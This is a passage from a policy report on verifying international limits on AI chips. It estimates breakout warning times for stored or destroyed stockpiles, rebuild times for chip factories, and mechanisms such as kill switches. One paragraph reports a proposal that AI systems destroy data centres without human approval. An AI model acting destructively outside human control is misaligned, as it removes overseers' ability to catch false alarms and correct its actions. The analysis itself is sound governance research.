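| Trigger | Breakouts that set it off | False alarms among ten countries | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 84% | About one a year | 8% |
| One particular sign | 60% | One every two years | 11% |
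| Both signs | 36% | One every 40 years | 59% |

No single rule keeps both false alarms and missed breakouts low. Requiring both signs makes false alarms rare but misses nearly two-thirds of breakouts. Negotiators could let either sign trigger an inspection, since an inspection does little harm if the alarm is false. They could reserve sanctions or force for cases where both signs appear or a mass breaking of seals is confirmed.

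Using force automatically would be the most dangerous option. Isegoria's passage on missiles describes a system that can react within fifteen minutes as a strong deterrent, but one that poses "an awful choice" when its owners think they have warning but are not quite sure. A breakout lasting weeks leaves more time to check, and an agreement that required a strike on a fixed day would waste that time.

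A trigger that released everyone's chips could cause the race it was meant to prevent. Iklé predicted that a violator would not fear a response that merely restored the old balance, because its position would be "heads you lose, tails we're even". Letting other governments restart their stockpiles is such a response. After a false alarm, it would also cause the first real restart. The accused government would see seals breaking in other countries and could reasonably conclude that a breakout had begun there.

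## Warning when the chips have been destroyed

A government whose surplus chips were destroyed under an agreement has to obtain new ones before it can attempt a breakout. If chip factories still run, a government that controls a leading one could have 100,000 new chips in about four to six months. If other governments have made sure that the factories and the companies that equip them are gone too, rebuilding could take a decade.

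### If the factories still run

Lithography machines project an AI chip's circuit patterns onto a blank silicon wafer layer by layer, with hundreds of other steps in between. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data. Testing and server assembly come last. A leading factory needs about three to four months to finish a wafer, and the later stages take another one or two months, or roughly 120–180 days in total (own estimate). Making the memory takes about as long but can happen at the same time.

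The number of chips matters much less than this wait. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled during the year, so sales in 2025 came to about 13 million. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world makes about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 91,000 a day (own calculation):

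100,000 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 1 day

1,000,000 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 11 days

No single government controls all of this output, so smaller shares are more realistic. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates. The Chinese company Huawei sold about 132,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The next table adds the 120–180 days of manufacturing to the days of output that each target requires (own calculation).

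| Output available | Days to 100,000 | Days to one million |
|---|---|---|
| World output in 2026 | 121–181 | 131–191 |
| A tenth of world output | 131–191 | 231–291 |
| Google's TPUs, late 2026 rate | 125–185 | 166–226 |
| Huawei, late 2025 rate | 190–250 | 817–877 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and an error of that size would barely change the top row. Adjusting idle production lines would add weeks or months. Like chips from a warehouse, the new chips also have to be installed in a data centre, but crews can install early batches while the factory makes later ones.

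Destroying the chips alone would therefore delay a government with access to a leading factory by only months. China would need longer if it had to rely on Huawei. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Replacing them at Huawei's 2025 production rate would take more than two years, not counting manufacturing time, though that rate is likely to rise.

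The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. This gives Taiwan an unusual position in any agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits IAEA inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips.

If factories were still making AI chips for permitted uses, a government could avoid the four to six months by seizing chips that were nearly finished. At the 2026 rate, between 11 and 16 million H100-equivalents are in production at any time, and 100,000 leave the last stage about every 26 hours (own calculation). More chips are between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, so 4 to 8 million were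 not yet installed. An agreement to destroy only installed chips would miss both groups.

### Inspectors at the factory

Once the chips have been destroyed, production monitoring replaces seals. The first violation is then starting production of a banned wafer or diverting a finished chip, and factory inspectors are most likely to notice it.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would track new AI chips from the manufacture of processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation at declared sites. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors cannot track chips well enough. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally transfer chips to each other, but each transfer of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might leave the agreement. A factory can go on making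 chips for much longer than the few years that a chip is useful.

Monitoring permitted production requires very accurate counting. A country that diverted 0.3% of the world's 2026 output would have 100,000 H100-equivalents within a year (own calculation). Estimates from company accounts could not reveal such a small loss, because they can be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Inspectors would need serial numbers and their own counts at each stage, including counts of faulty chips, since a factory manager could report good chips as scrap.

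Confirming that a factory makes no AI chips is simpler. TSMC uses some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, but the products are easy to tell apart because AI chips have much more HBM and large circuits for multiplying matrices. A factory that switches from phone chips to AI chips also needs a new set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns. If an inspector finds the masks or the first wafers, other governments have about four months before the first chips are ready, even if the owner expels the inspectors. If the chips are stored in place instead, those governments may have only a week before the whole cluster is running.

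Under the draft, monitoring of a factory would end once inspectors had overseen its closure. This leaves a gap similar to the problem of emptied AI halls. If the clean room, power supply and water treatment plant remained, an owner could install new machines years later and save much of the construction time. Occasional visits or satellite images would be a cheap way to prevent this.

### If governments dismantle the factories too

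Scher and colleagues say that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary AI infrastructure. They give no calculation, but several projects partly test this estimate.

Building a chip factory takes much less than ten years. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took from April 2022 to December 2024. Both projects had experienced staff and could buy machines from established suppliers. If those suppliers survived, a government could probably have a new factory in three to four years.

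Replacing the suppliers is harder. The best processors require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, with optics from the German company Zeiss. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its machines in volume production until about 2019. China has been trying to build its own. According to press reports in December 2025, a team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, about eleven years after the effort began.

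These cases support the estimate of a decade for EUV, but a government can make AI chips without it. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, using only older lithography machines, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors without EUV now. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, and Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has about an eighth. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 317,000 A100s, which would draw nearly twice as much power (own calculation). Dismantling only EUV machines would make a violator's cluster larger and easier to spot, but would not delay it by ten years.

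The next table gives this report's own estimates for different degrees of dismantling.

| Removed along with the chips | Time until the first new chips |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4–6 months |
| Production lines for HBM and AI packaging | 1–2 years |
| Leading factories and EUV machines as well | 1–3 years, for slower chips from older factories |
| All factories at 28 nanometres or better | 3–4 years |
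| The makers of their machines as well | 8–15 years |

Process names like "28 nanometres" refer to generations of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Scher and colleagues set their limit for an advanced chip at 28 nanometres, which chipmakers introduced around 2011. Their estimate of a "decade or more" is about right for the last row of the table and far too long for the others.

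A violator might need less time than even the last row gives, because it wouldn't need a commercial industry. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. If nine in ten were faulty, no company could stay in business, but a government would still get six good processors from each wafer and could make 100,000 from about 16,700 wafers. That would take a large factory less than a month, or a pilot line that handles 1,000 wafers a month about 17 months. A single EUV machine, working at half its rated speed of 160 wafers an hour and exposing each wafer 14 times, could finish the EUV exposures in about four months (own calculations). Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every machine, as well as the chips. The rebuilders would also know that the technology works, and might have surviving documents, former employees and AI models to help them.

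### Signs of renewed production

Rebuilding a chip industry takes years of visible work, and much of that work depends on a few companies. The times in the next table are this report's own estimates and assume that these suppliers still exist.

| Sign | Who is likely to notice | Time before the first chips | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for lithography machines | ASML, Zeiss | 2–4 years | Phone or car chips |
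| Clean-room construction | Satellite analysts, local officials | 1½–3 years | Other chips, drugs, displays |
| Hiring of chip engineers | Former employers, interviewers | 1–5 years | Optics, medical equipment |
| New HBM or AI packaging lines | The few existing makers | 6–24 months | Hardly any under a ban |
| Special materials | Suppliers, customs | 4–12 months | Older chips |

Orders for EUV machines are the best warning sign. Transceivers have dozens of makers, but inspectors in a single office at ASML could see every order for EUV machines in the world. ASML ships only a few dozen a year, and each costs well over $100 million, so a buyer could not split an order into small lots. The machines also need ASML's engineers for installation and repairs, so an owner would struggle to keep one running if ASML stopped servicing it.

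Memory production is nearly as concentrated, with three companies making almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under a ban on AI chips, HBM production would be a particularly clear warning sign, because few other products need so much HBM.

Clean rooms are harder to interpret. A chip factory is a huge building with its own plants for purified water and gases, and satellites can follow its construction for two years or more. But a factory for car chips looks much the same from above, so an inspector would have to see the machines inside to tell them apart. A pilot line might also fit into an existing university or industrial building, where satellites would see no construction.

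People matter more for rebuilding than for a restart. No single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, which is one reason Chinese espionage has had less success there than in other industries. To rebuild, a government would have to bring together hundreds or thousands of specialists in optics, chemistry and factory control, while a restart needs a few hundred people with skills common in ordinary data centres. The interviews that the MIRI draft proposes for AI researchers could also cover these chip specialists.

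Purchases of some materials would help date a restart of production. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the circuit pattern, usually keeps for less than about a year, so a buyer cannot stock up long in advance. High-purity quartz keeps indefinitely, but most of it comes from one district around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. It is made into crucibles for melting silicon, which goes into solar panels as well as chips, so a single order could be for either.

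All of this works best while the specialised suppliers exist and cooperate. After a complete dismantling, a government would have to recreate the suppliers at home, and no foreign company would receive an order. Outsiders might then see very little. The public learned of the Chinese prototype most of a year after the team had finished it, though intelligence services may have known sooner. That was still at least two years before the government's own target date for working chips. A ten-month delay in recognising a breakout from storage would make any response too late, but after the chips have been destroyed, the same delay would use up only part of the warning time.

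### Dismantling the industry or monitoring it

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the industry that makes them. The main companies are in the United States and allied countries, so a few governments could shut them down. Krueger would compensate the owners and offer to buy any unrecorded chips, perhaps for well above their market price. Governments might have to watch former industry workers, but they would not need mass surveillance.

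Krueger's strongest argument is that if governments leave the chips alone, they might monitor more and more of what people do with computers as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. Or they might panic after an unexpected disaster and bomb data centres. He thinks dismantling the chips avoids both, but becomes less effective with every year of delay as chips and manufacturing knowledge spread. Dismantling would also solve the main problem of a sealed stockpile, since governments that need 90 days or even a year to respond would usually have time.

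Krueger may underestimate how much people would lose. He says that consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved only slightly in ten years. But the same factories make AI chips and the chips for phones and laptops, and a serious delay requires dismantling older machines that make chips for cars and medical equipment. AI computing power is also used for much besides developing the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Other uses probably include recommendation systems, biology, robotics and image generation.

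This is the main reason Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep the chips under monitoring. Their draft would leave existing models in use and let inspectors approve training for self-driving cars and medical technology. The researchers concede that keeping the chips might make breakout time too short, but are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop a violator.

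The disagreement is largely about how much to trust governments to act quickly. Inspectors can strengthen verification, but they cannot make governments act, and the cases of North Korea and Iran give little reason to assume that governments will. The risk of inaction matters much more for idle chips than for chips in permitted use, because idle chips provide no current benefit to offset it. Governments could keep the useful chips, destroy the surplus, and stop or tightly limit production. The remaining stock would shrink as chips wore out, while existing models would stay available for some years.

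### Hidden chips in a world without declared ones

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks dismantling the supply chain is plausibly as good as his own group's plan, or better. However, he notes that a secret project with 100,000 chips has little strategic value when other countries have millions, but might have a great deal if everyone else has destroyed theirs.

Kokotajlo imagines a 2040 in which the economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, but talks on restarting AI development safely are making no progress. A secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years after that. He thinks it is not obvious whether this world would be more or less dangerous than one that had kept its chips.

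The figures support his claim. At the end of 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents were 0.5% of all those sold. If all other chips were destroyed, they would be the world's entire stock. This advantage would shrink as chips wore out, since a secret project could not easily buy replacements. The failure rate used earlier implies about 13,500 hardware faults a year in a cluster of this size. If half of these faults destroyed a chip (an illustrative figure), about half the cluster would survive ten years of use. But a tenfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for that loss (own calculation).

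Other governments would also have fewer ways to respond. They could restart stored chips within weeks, at the risk of setting off a race, but without chips or factories they could not catch up for years and would have to find the project and stop it.

A secret project might be easier to find in some respects once the chips have been destroyed. Any large AI cluster would be illegal, so inspectors who found one would not have to establish what it was computing. The project also could not hide within a permitted industry or take technicians and spare parts from it. These advantages would help only if inspectors began searching early and kept searching. Governments would have a strong reason to account for everyone else's chips before destroying their own.

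### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson has the opposite worry, about computing power that everyone knows about. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he criticises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China largely pause improvements in AI software but keep building chips. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder because they do no harm while the rules hold, but if the agreement collapses, their owners can turn them all to AI research at once. He worries that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster.

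The plan's estimates imply that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that started late in the plan would therefore be roughly 5⁴, or 625, times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt one, and a government that feared a rival might then attempt it first.

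A sealed stockpile could also contribute to an intelligence explosion, but it is less dangerous than running chips. It takes at least a week to restart, whereas running chips can change tasks almost immediately, and it doesn't grow if production has stopped. By the same estimate, unsealing enough chips to double a country's computing power would make an intelligence explosion about 1.6 times as fast (own calculation). Davidson points out that extra speed changes little for someone who already considers catastrophe 99% likely. The extra computing power matters much more if a shortage of it would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

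Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres after a violation. Forethought argues that the chip factories would have to be destroyed too, because the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. The 121–181 days calculated above for 100,000 chips support this. But the loss would be enormous, and a government might prefer to join the race. Davidson would therefore limit hardware from the start and let software improve slowly, since governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. He acknowledges that better software is harder to keep from secret projects and may be harder to make safe.

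Sealed stocks could discourage governments from carrying out the threat to destroy each other's data centres. Under Plan A, countries also keep chips in "cold storage", out of reach of the mutual destruction, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. The United States would hold 80% of this reserve and China 8%. If both sides lost their running data centres, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. The Chinese government would know this, and might leave the American data centres standing even if the United States violated the deal. Making the reserves equal, or destroying both, would remove that reason for hesitating.

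## Stored and destroyed stocks compared

Governments that need 90 days to respond cannot rely on any form of storage for 100,000 chips if the owner prepares well. Destroying the chips would give them at least 170 days of warning, even if the chip factories were still running. Governments that can respond within five weeks would have enough time even if the chips were stored in place. This assumes that others learn of the first forbidden act within a day.

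### Five cases, open and covert

In every case, the target is for 100,000 H100-equivalents to complete 10²⁶ operations, which takes 29 days. In an open breakout, the owner makes no effort to hide and does all the work after day 0, so P is zero and any preparation adds to S. In a covert breakout, the owner prepares and gives innocent explanations for it before cutting a seal or starting a banned wafer.

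The figures for storage come from the restart schedules. New chips take 120–180 days to manufacture and another 22–64 days to install. The installation time is the warehouse schedule minus the time for removal from custody. Changing over the production lines adds up to 90 days (own estimate). For dismantled factories, the table assumes that every factory at 28 nanometres or better is gone but the makers of the machines survive, so the first new chips take three to four years. It also assumes that an owner rebuilding openly commits the first forbidden act on the day construction starts.

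In the covert rows, D is a range. At worst, analysts believe every innocent explanation and recognise the breakout on day 1, from a seal or a factory inspector. At best, they recognise it from the preparations:

- day −60 for replacement parts ordered 90 days ahead
- day −27 for a cooling test that sets off the meter in an empty hall
- day −60 for a change to the production lines
- day −615 for a clean room that satellites photograph three years before the first chips and analysts take ten months to identify

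The table gives all quantities in days (own calculation; the 90-day response time is illustrative).

| Case | Breakout | P | S | T | D | W | Margin, W − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-place storage | Open | 0 | 7–60 | 29 | 1 | 35–88 | −55 to −2 |
| In-place storage | Covert | 0–30 | 7–30 | 29 | 1 | 35–58 | −55 to −32 |
| Stripped storage | Open | 0 | 46–236 | 29 | 1 | 74–264 | −16 to 174 |
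| Stripped storage | Covert | 30–180 | 16–56 | 29 | −60 to 1 | 44–145 | −46 to 55 |
| Warehouse, powered hall available | Open | 0 | 24–99 | 29 | 1 | 52–127 | −38 to 37 |
| Warehouse, powered hall available | Covert | 0–30 | 24–69 | 29 | −27 to 1 | 52–125 | −38 to 35 |
| Destroyed, factories running | Open | 0 | 142–334 | 29 | 1 | 170–362 | 80 to 272 |
| Destroyed, factories running | Covert | 0–90 | 142–244 | 29 | −60 to 1 | 170–333 | 80 to 243 |
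| Destroyed, factories dismantled | Open | 0 | 1,117–1,524 | 29 | 1 | 1,145–1,552 | 1,055 to 1,462 |
| Destroyed, factories dismantled | Covert | 975–1,280 | 142–244 | 29 | −615 to 1 | 170–888 | 80 to 798 |

One end of each range assumes that every step takes its shortest time and the other that every step takes its longest, so most real cases would fall in between. The table does not account for insider reports, though a believable one could lead to earlier recognition in any row.

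In-place storage fails in both of its rows, and destruction passes in all four of its rows. The two other forms of storage could pass or fail, depending mostly on what the owner has ready on day 0.

### What changes the ranking

Stripped storage gives more warning than a warehouse if the owner has to find replacement parts after cutting the seals. If the owner already has the parts, and nobody connected their purchase with a restart, warning time falls from 74–264 days to 44–84, which is less than the 52–97 days for a warehouse under the same conditions. A set of spare transceivers, costing about $124 million, is enough to cause this reversal.

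Warning time for chips stored in a warehouse depends just as much on whether the owner has a hall ready. An owner who has only an empty factory with utilities needs about 103 more days at the speed seen in Memphis, which raises warning time to 155–200 days.

Run time and response time are the same in every row of this table, so they do not affect the ranking, but they do determine which cases leave enough time to respond. The size of the stock does not affect every case equally, because a larger stock shortens the run only if the chips still exist.

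### Longer breakouts and earlier recognition

Scher and colleagues argue that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time because a violator would have to develop chip production, "a lengthy and conspicuous process". The length of the process gives others more time after the first forbidden act, whether or not they noticed any preparations, but its conspicuousness helps only if they notice it and draw the right conclusion.

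Destroying the chips while the factories keep running, rather than storing them in place, raises the covert breakout time from 36–59 days to 171–273. Other governments still recognise the breakout on day 1 if they missed the preparations, so the whole gain of 135–214 days comes from the breakout taking longer and does not depend on skilled analysis.

Dismantling the factories as well does not lengthen the covert breakout time, which remains 171–273 days, because the count begins when the first banned wafer is started. By then the owner has already rebuilt a factory, perhaps describing it as a plant for car chips. Satellites might have photographed the construction years earlier. Warning time could reach 888 days if analysts recognized the factory's purpose, but if they believed the story about car chips, it would be as little as 170 days, the same as if the factories had never been dismantled.

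An agreement can turn some of the preparation time into warning time by banning the preparation itself. If building an undeclared chip factory were forbidden, day 0 would be the day construction began, and an openly rebuilt factory would give more than three years of warning. A secret factory would have no resident inspectors to report the first banned wafer, so inspectors might not discover the violation until long after day 0, and warning time could fall below 170 days.

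For storage, a ban on undeclared stocks of network parts would likewise make buying them the first forbidden act.

### More chips, late recognition and other response times

The next table starts from the worst covert case, in which nobody recognises the preparations. The first column of figures gives the warning time when recognition comes on day 1, and the other columns change one input at a time. All figures are in days and are this report's own calculations.

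| Case | W, recognition on day 1 | W with a million chips | W, recognition on day 30 | Margin if R is 30 | Margin if R is 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-place | 35–58 | 9–32 | 6–29 | 5 to 28 | −145 to −122 |
| Stripped | 44–84 | 18–58 | 15–55 | 14 to 54 | −136 to −96 |
| Warehouse, hall available | 52–97 | 26–71 | 23–68 | 22 to 67 | −128 to −83 |
| Destroyed, factories running or already rebuilt | 170–272 | About 166–268 | 141–243 | 140 to 242 | −10 to 92 |

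A factory that the owner has to rebuild after day 0 leaves 1,145–1,552 days, so none of these changes would matter much.

The figures for a million stored chips assume that restarting them takes no longer than restarting 100,000. This probably understates the time governments would have to stop the breakout, because the owner would need ten times as many working links and far more power. But even if the restart took two weeks longer, the fastest in-place breakout would leave them only 23 days.

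The size of a destroyed stock hardly matters, because the factories determine how quickly the violator gets new chips. The figure in the table assumes control of a tenth of world output, about 9,100 H100-equivalents a day. A violator with that supply would start the run before it had a million chips. If each day's chips joined the run once installed, the cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations about 25 days after the first chips started, compared with 29 days for 100,000 chips that all start together. The case for destruction is therefore stronger when the stock is larger.

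Late recognition shortens the warning time by the same number of days in every row, but stored stocks give less warning to begin with. If seals fail and analysts recognise a restart on day 30, they have 6 days left in the fastest in-place breakout and 141 in the fastest breakout after destruction, which is enough for a 90-day response.

The clearest way for negotiators to choose is by how long governments need to respond. In-place storage reliably leaves enough time if they need up to 35 days, stripped storage up to 44, and a warehouse up to 52. If they need between 52 and 170 days, only destruction is reliable. If they need more than 170 days, they would have to destroy the chips, dismantle factories and recognise any rebuilding early.

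These limits are for a 29-day run. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the same run would take about 10 days after one year. The in-place limit would then fall from 35 days to about 16, and the warehouse limit from 52 to about 33. Destruction would still leave about 151 days. Governments that chose storage because their response time was just within the limit might therefore have to reconsider within a year.

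### When storage comes close to destruction

Storing the chips in a warehouse is nearly as good as destroying them if the owner has nowhere to run them. If the owner starts with an empty factory building and installs the chips as fast as was done in Memphis, storage leaves 155–200 days of warning. Destruction leaves 170–272 days if chip factories are running. A violator whose chips were destroyed can prepare a hall while the chip factories make new ones, so lacking a hall adds little to the warning time after destruction.

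If both owners need a new data centre, the one with stored chips has almost no advantage over the one whose chips were destroyed. Construction takes most of two years, long enough to manufacture 100,000 chips several times over. Dismantling or repurposing the old halls could therefore be nearly as effective as destroying the chips, provided that inspectors would notice new halls.

Stripped storage gives nearly as much warning as destruction only if replacement parts are slow to obtain after day 0. At the slow end of the earlier estimate, getting them takes 180 days and warning time reaches 264 days. That much warning requires inspectors to know about the owner's spares, and suppliers to refuse or report new orders. Neither safeguard helps if the owner can take the parts from a permitted data centre.

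Storing chips gives much less warning than destroying them if the owner has bought the necessary parts in advance, kept a powered hall, or can free one by switching off other servers. The gap is even larger for a stockpile of a million chips. Storing chips in place always gives much less warning than destroying them, because the owner already has everything the chips need to run.

### Ways to gain time without destroying everything

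The next table gives estimates of how many days of warning each measure adds for 100,000 stored chips. The figures are this report's own calculations, based on the restart schedules and the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. Not all of the days can be added together, because some measures delay work that different crews could do at the same time.

| Measure | Days added | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
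| Keeping network parts apart from the chips | 9–26, or 39–206 if the owner has no spares | Labour; about $124 million of transceivers out of use | The owner buys a second set |
| Removing a hall's large transformers | 28–58 | The hall loses most of its value for computing | Turbines, or another powered hall |
| Storage in a third country | About 7 if the host releases the chips, 118–175 if it refuses | Transport, guards and fees | The owner persuades the host or takes the chips by force |
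| Destroying half the stock | 29 | Chips worth $1.6 billion | Better algorithms cancel the gain in about 8 months |
| Destroying nine-tenths of the stock | 264 | Chips worth $2.8 billion | Better algorithms cancel the gain in about 2 years |
| Remote seals instead of 90-day visits | Up to 89 | Equipment and maintenance | No warning before day 0; false alarms during outages |
| 14 days' notice before moving chips | 0–14 | Slower lawful transfers | The owner gives no notice |
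| 12 months' notice of withdrawal | 0–365 | Less freedom to leave | The owner breaks the agreement instead of leaving it |

Storing network parts away from the chips is a good first step because it costs little and adds at least nine days to the warning time, even if the owner has spares. Inspectors should hold the removed parts at another site, because an owner who can collect them from the next building doesn't need to buy replacements.

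For chips that stay in use, Scher and colleagues suggest replacing fast network cables with slow ones. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than running finished models, so the chips could still run models for customers. To train on them, the owner would have to install a fast network, which takes 10–30 days by the earlier estimate. But the chips would already have power and cooling, and a training method that needed less bandwidth would weaken the restriction.

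Removing the transformers costs owners more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the time needed to get power affects the returns from a data centre more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Owners would probably resist giving up a power connection, even if they didn't expect to run AI chips at the site again.

The warning time from storage abroad depends on whether the host releases the chips. Distance alone adds little, because 12,500 servers at about 130 kilograms each weigh some 1,600 tonnes, which large cargo aircraft can carry in about 16 flights. If the host refuses to release the chips, the owner has to make new ones, just as it would if inspectors had destroyed the old ones. The host therefore has to be a country that the owner cannot easily bribe, threaten or invade.

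Destroying part of a stock lengthens the run, but only slightly until few chips are left. Destroying half of a million-chip stock adds about 3 days, while destroying half of a 100,000-chip stock adds 29. For a 90-day response to succeed against the fastest in-place restart, the run has to take at least 84 days, so the owner could keep at most about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips were in a warehouse with a hall ready for them, the limit would be about 44,000. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, the in-place limit would fall to about 12,000. The limits would have to apply to all the chips a government could bring together, because otherwise it could combine several small stocks.

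Destroying the chips probably costs less than the table indicates. An agreement that leaves owners with surplus chips also removes much of the demand for them, so the chips might resell for a fraction of their 2025 price. Owners mainly lose the chance to use the chips if the rules change.

Notice periods mostly help with governments that want to leave lawfully. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control abroad or make them permanently inoperable. A government that complied would have no stockpile left when it withdrew, so one that wanted to use its chips would have no reason to comply. North Korea did not even wait the three months that the nuclear treaty required.

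The draft's dispute procedure can also use up warning time. A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself. If other governments then ask for an inspection, the council has to approve it before the 24-hour deadline for access starts. At least six of the 35 days in the fastest in-place breakout could pass before inspectors arrive. If a seal is broken, other governments should probably be allowed to skip the request for an explanation.

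Once owners have destroyed their chips, the draft's council could also gain time by capping yearly chip production so that a member could not build up a stock and then leave. If a violator could make only 1% of 2026 world output, about 900 H100-equivalents a day, breakout would take roughly 50 days longer than if it could make 10% (own calculation, with training starting as soon as the first chips are installed). The cap has to apply to factories' capacity, because if it limited only their actual output, the owner could restart idle lines on day 0.

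### Kill switches and data centres abroad

The AI Futures Project proposes shortening the response instead of lengthening the warning. Under its Plan A, which the project's *AI 2040* announcement calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the new chips and return to roughly their earlier balance.

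In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes two ways for the United States and China to be able to put each other's AI chips out of use. The first is a kill switch. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States, so either government could stop the other's chips by withholding the code. The second is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each government could send troops to seize the other's chips, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo would use both methods, because some people distrust a kill switch that someone might hack, while others think governments would never build their data centres so far from home.

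The sites are deliberately close to the rival. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that if they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might successfully defend its own, or the rival might decide that destroying them was not worthwhile. An owner that cannot defend a site has good reason to destroy the chips before leaving, so they could be destroyed without a missile strike.

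A working kill switch could cut the response time R from months to the time a government needs to make a decision. If that took 10 days, the response would come 25–48 days before a restart from in-place storage, whereas a 90-day response would come 32–55 days after it (own calculation; the 10 days are illustrative).

Tom Davidson raises several objections in the Forethought essay on dry tinder. An intelligence explosion on running chips might take only days, so even a short delay in detecting it could leave too little time to stop it. A violator might disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, copy its models elsewhere, or fly in troops to defend the site. A third power also complicates the arrangement. If China could reach only some European data centres and the United States only the others, neither country alone could stop Europe, and Europe and China could together carry out an intelligence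 explosion that the United States could not stop.

Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side avoids attacking for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the side that is supposed to punish a violation, since destroying its rival's data centres would mean losing its own. That loss would be immediate and enormous, while the danger from the violator's AI might still be in dispute. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would prevent governments from hesitating, but it would also remove the last chance to notice a false alarm.

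Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and regards this as useful, because governments would then destroy data centres only to prevent something they feared more, not over a trade dispute. He also accepts that a country might call the others' bluff if they thought its project would probably turn out fine. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, since governments would have had years to examine the risks.

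*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. In the scenario, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until one gives way. The critique also points out that a missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government could also use the switch for unrelated reasons. For example, China might gain by destroying both countries' stocks if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Kokotajlo replies that a better procedure would be welcome, and that even a loose arrangement is better than none.

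Host countries might also refuse. Canadians could object to hosting foreign data centres that another country has the right to attack. Kokotajlo suggests choosing a country that wants them, perhaps because it would otherwise have no AI industry. Such a host would gain influence because it could also destroy the chips on its territory, which would make choosing the host a difficult negotiation in itself.

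Most of these objections are weaker for a sealed stockpile than for running data centres. No economy depends on chips that are switched off, so a threat to destroy them is more believable and a mistake is less harmful. A broken seal is also much clearer evidence than a disputed training method. Even the fastest restart takes a week, and the run that follows takes days or weeks more, so a decision that takes several days can still come in time.

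This advantage disappears if the rival would respond by destroying data centres that are in use. Negotiators could limit retaliation to stored chips, so that a government that disabled a stockpile would risk only its own stockpile. Plan A instead keeps a reserve in cold storage beyond the rival's reach, which is meant to survive a collapse of the deal. One co-author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The reserve could then restart just when inspectors had lost access.

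Kill switches would also take time to install. Scher and colleagues, who mention mutual kill switches as a way to discourage withdrawal, think retrofitting existing chips with secure controls might take one to two years once the technology is ready. A sealed stockpile would be a convenient place to start, since inspectors have already counted the chips and no customers are using them. Until chips are retrofitted, siting them abroad is the only one of the two methods that would work. A warehouse is easier to put abroad than a working data centre because it needs little power and few staff.
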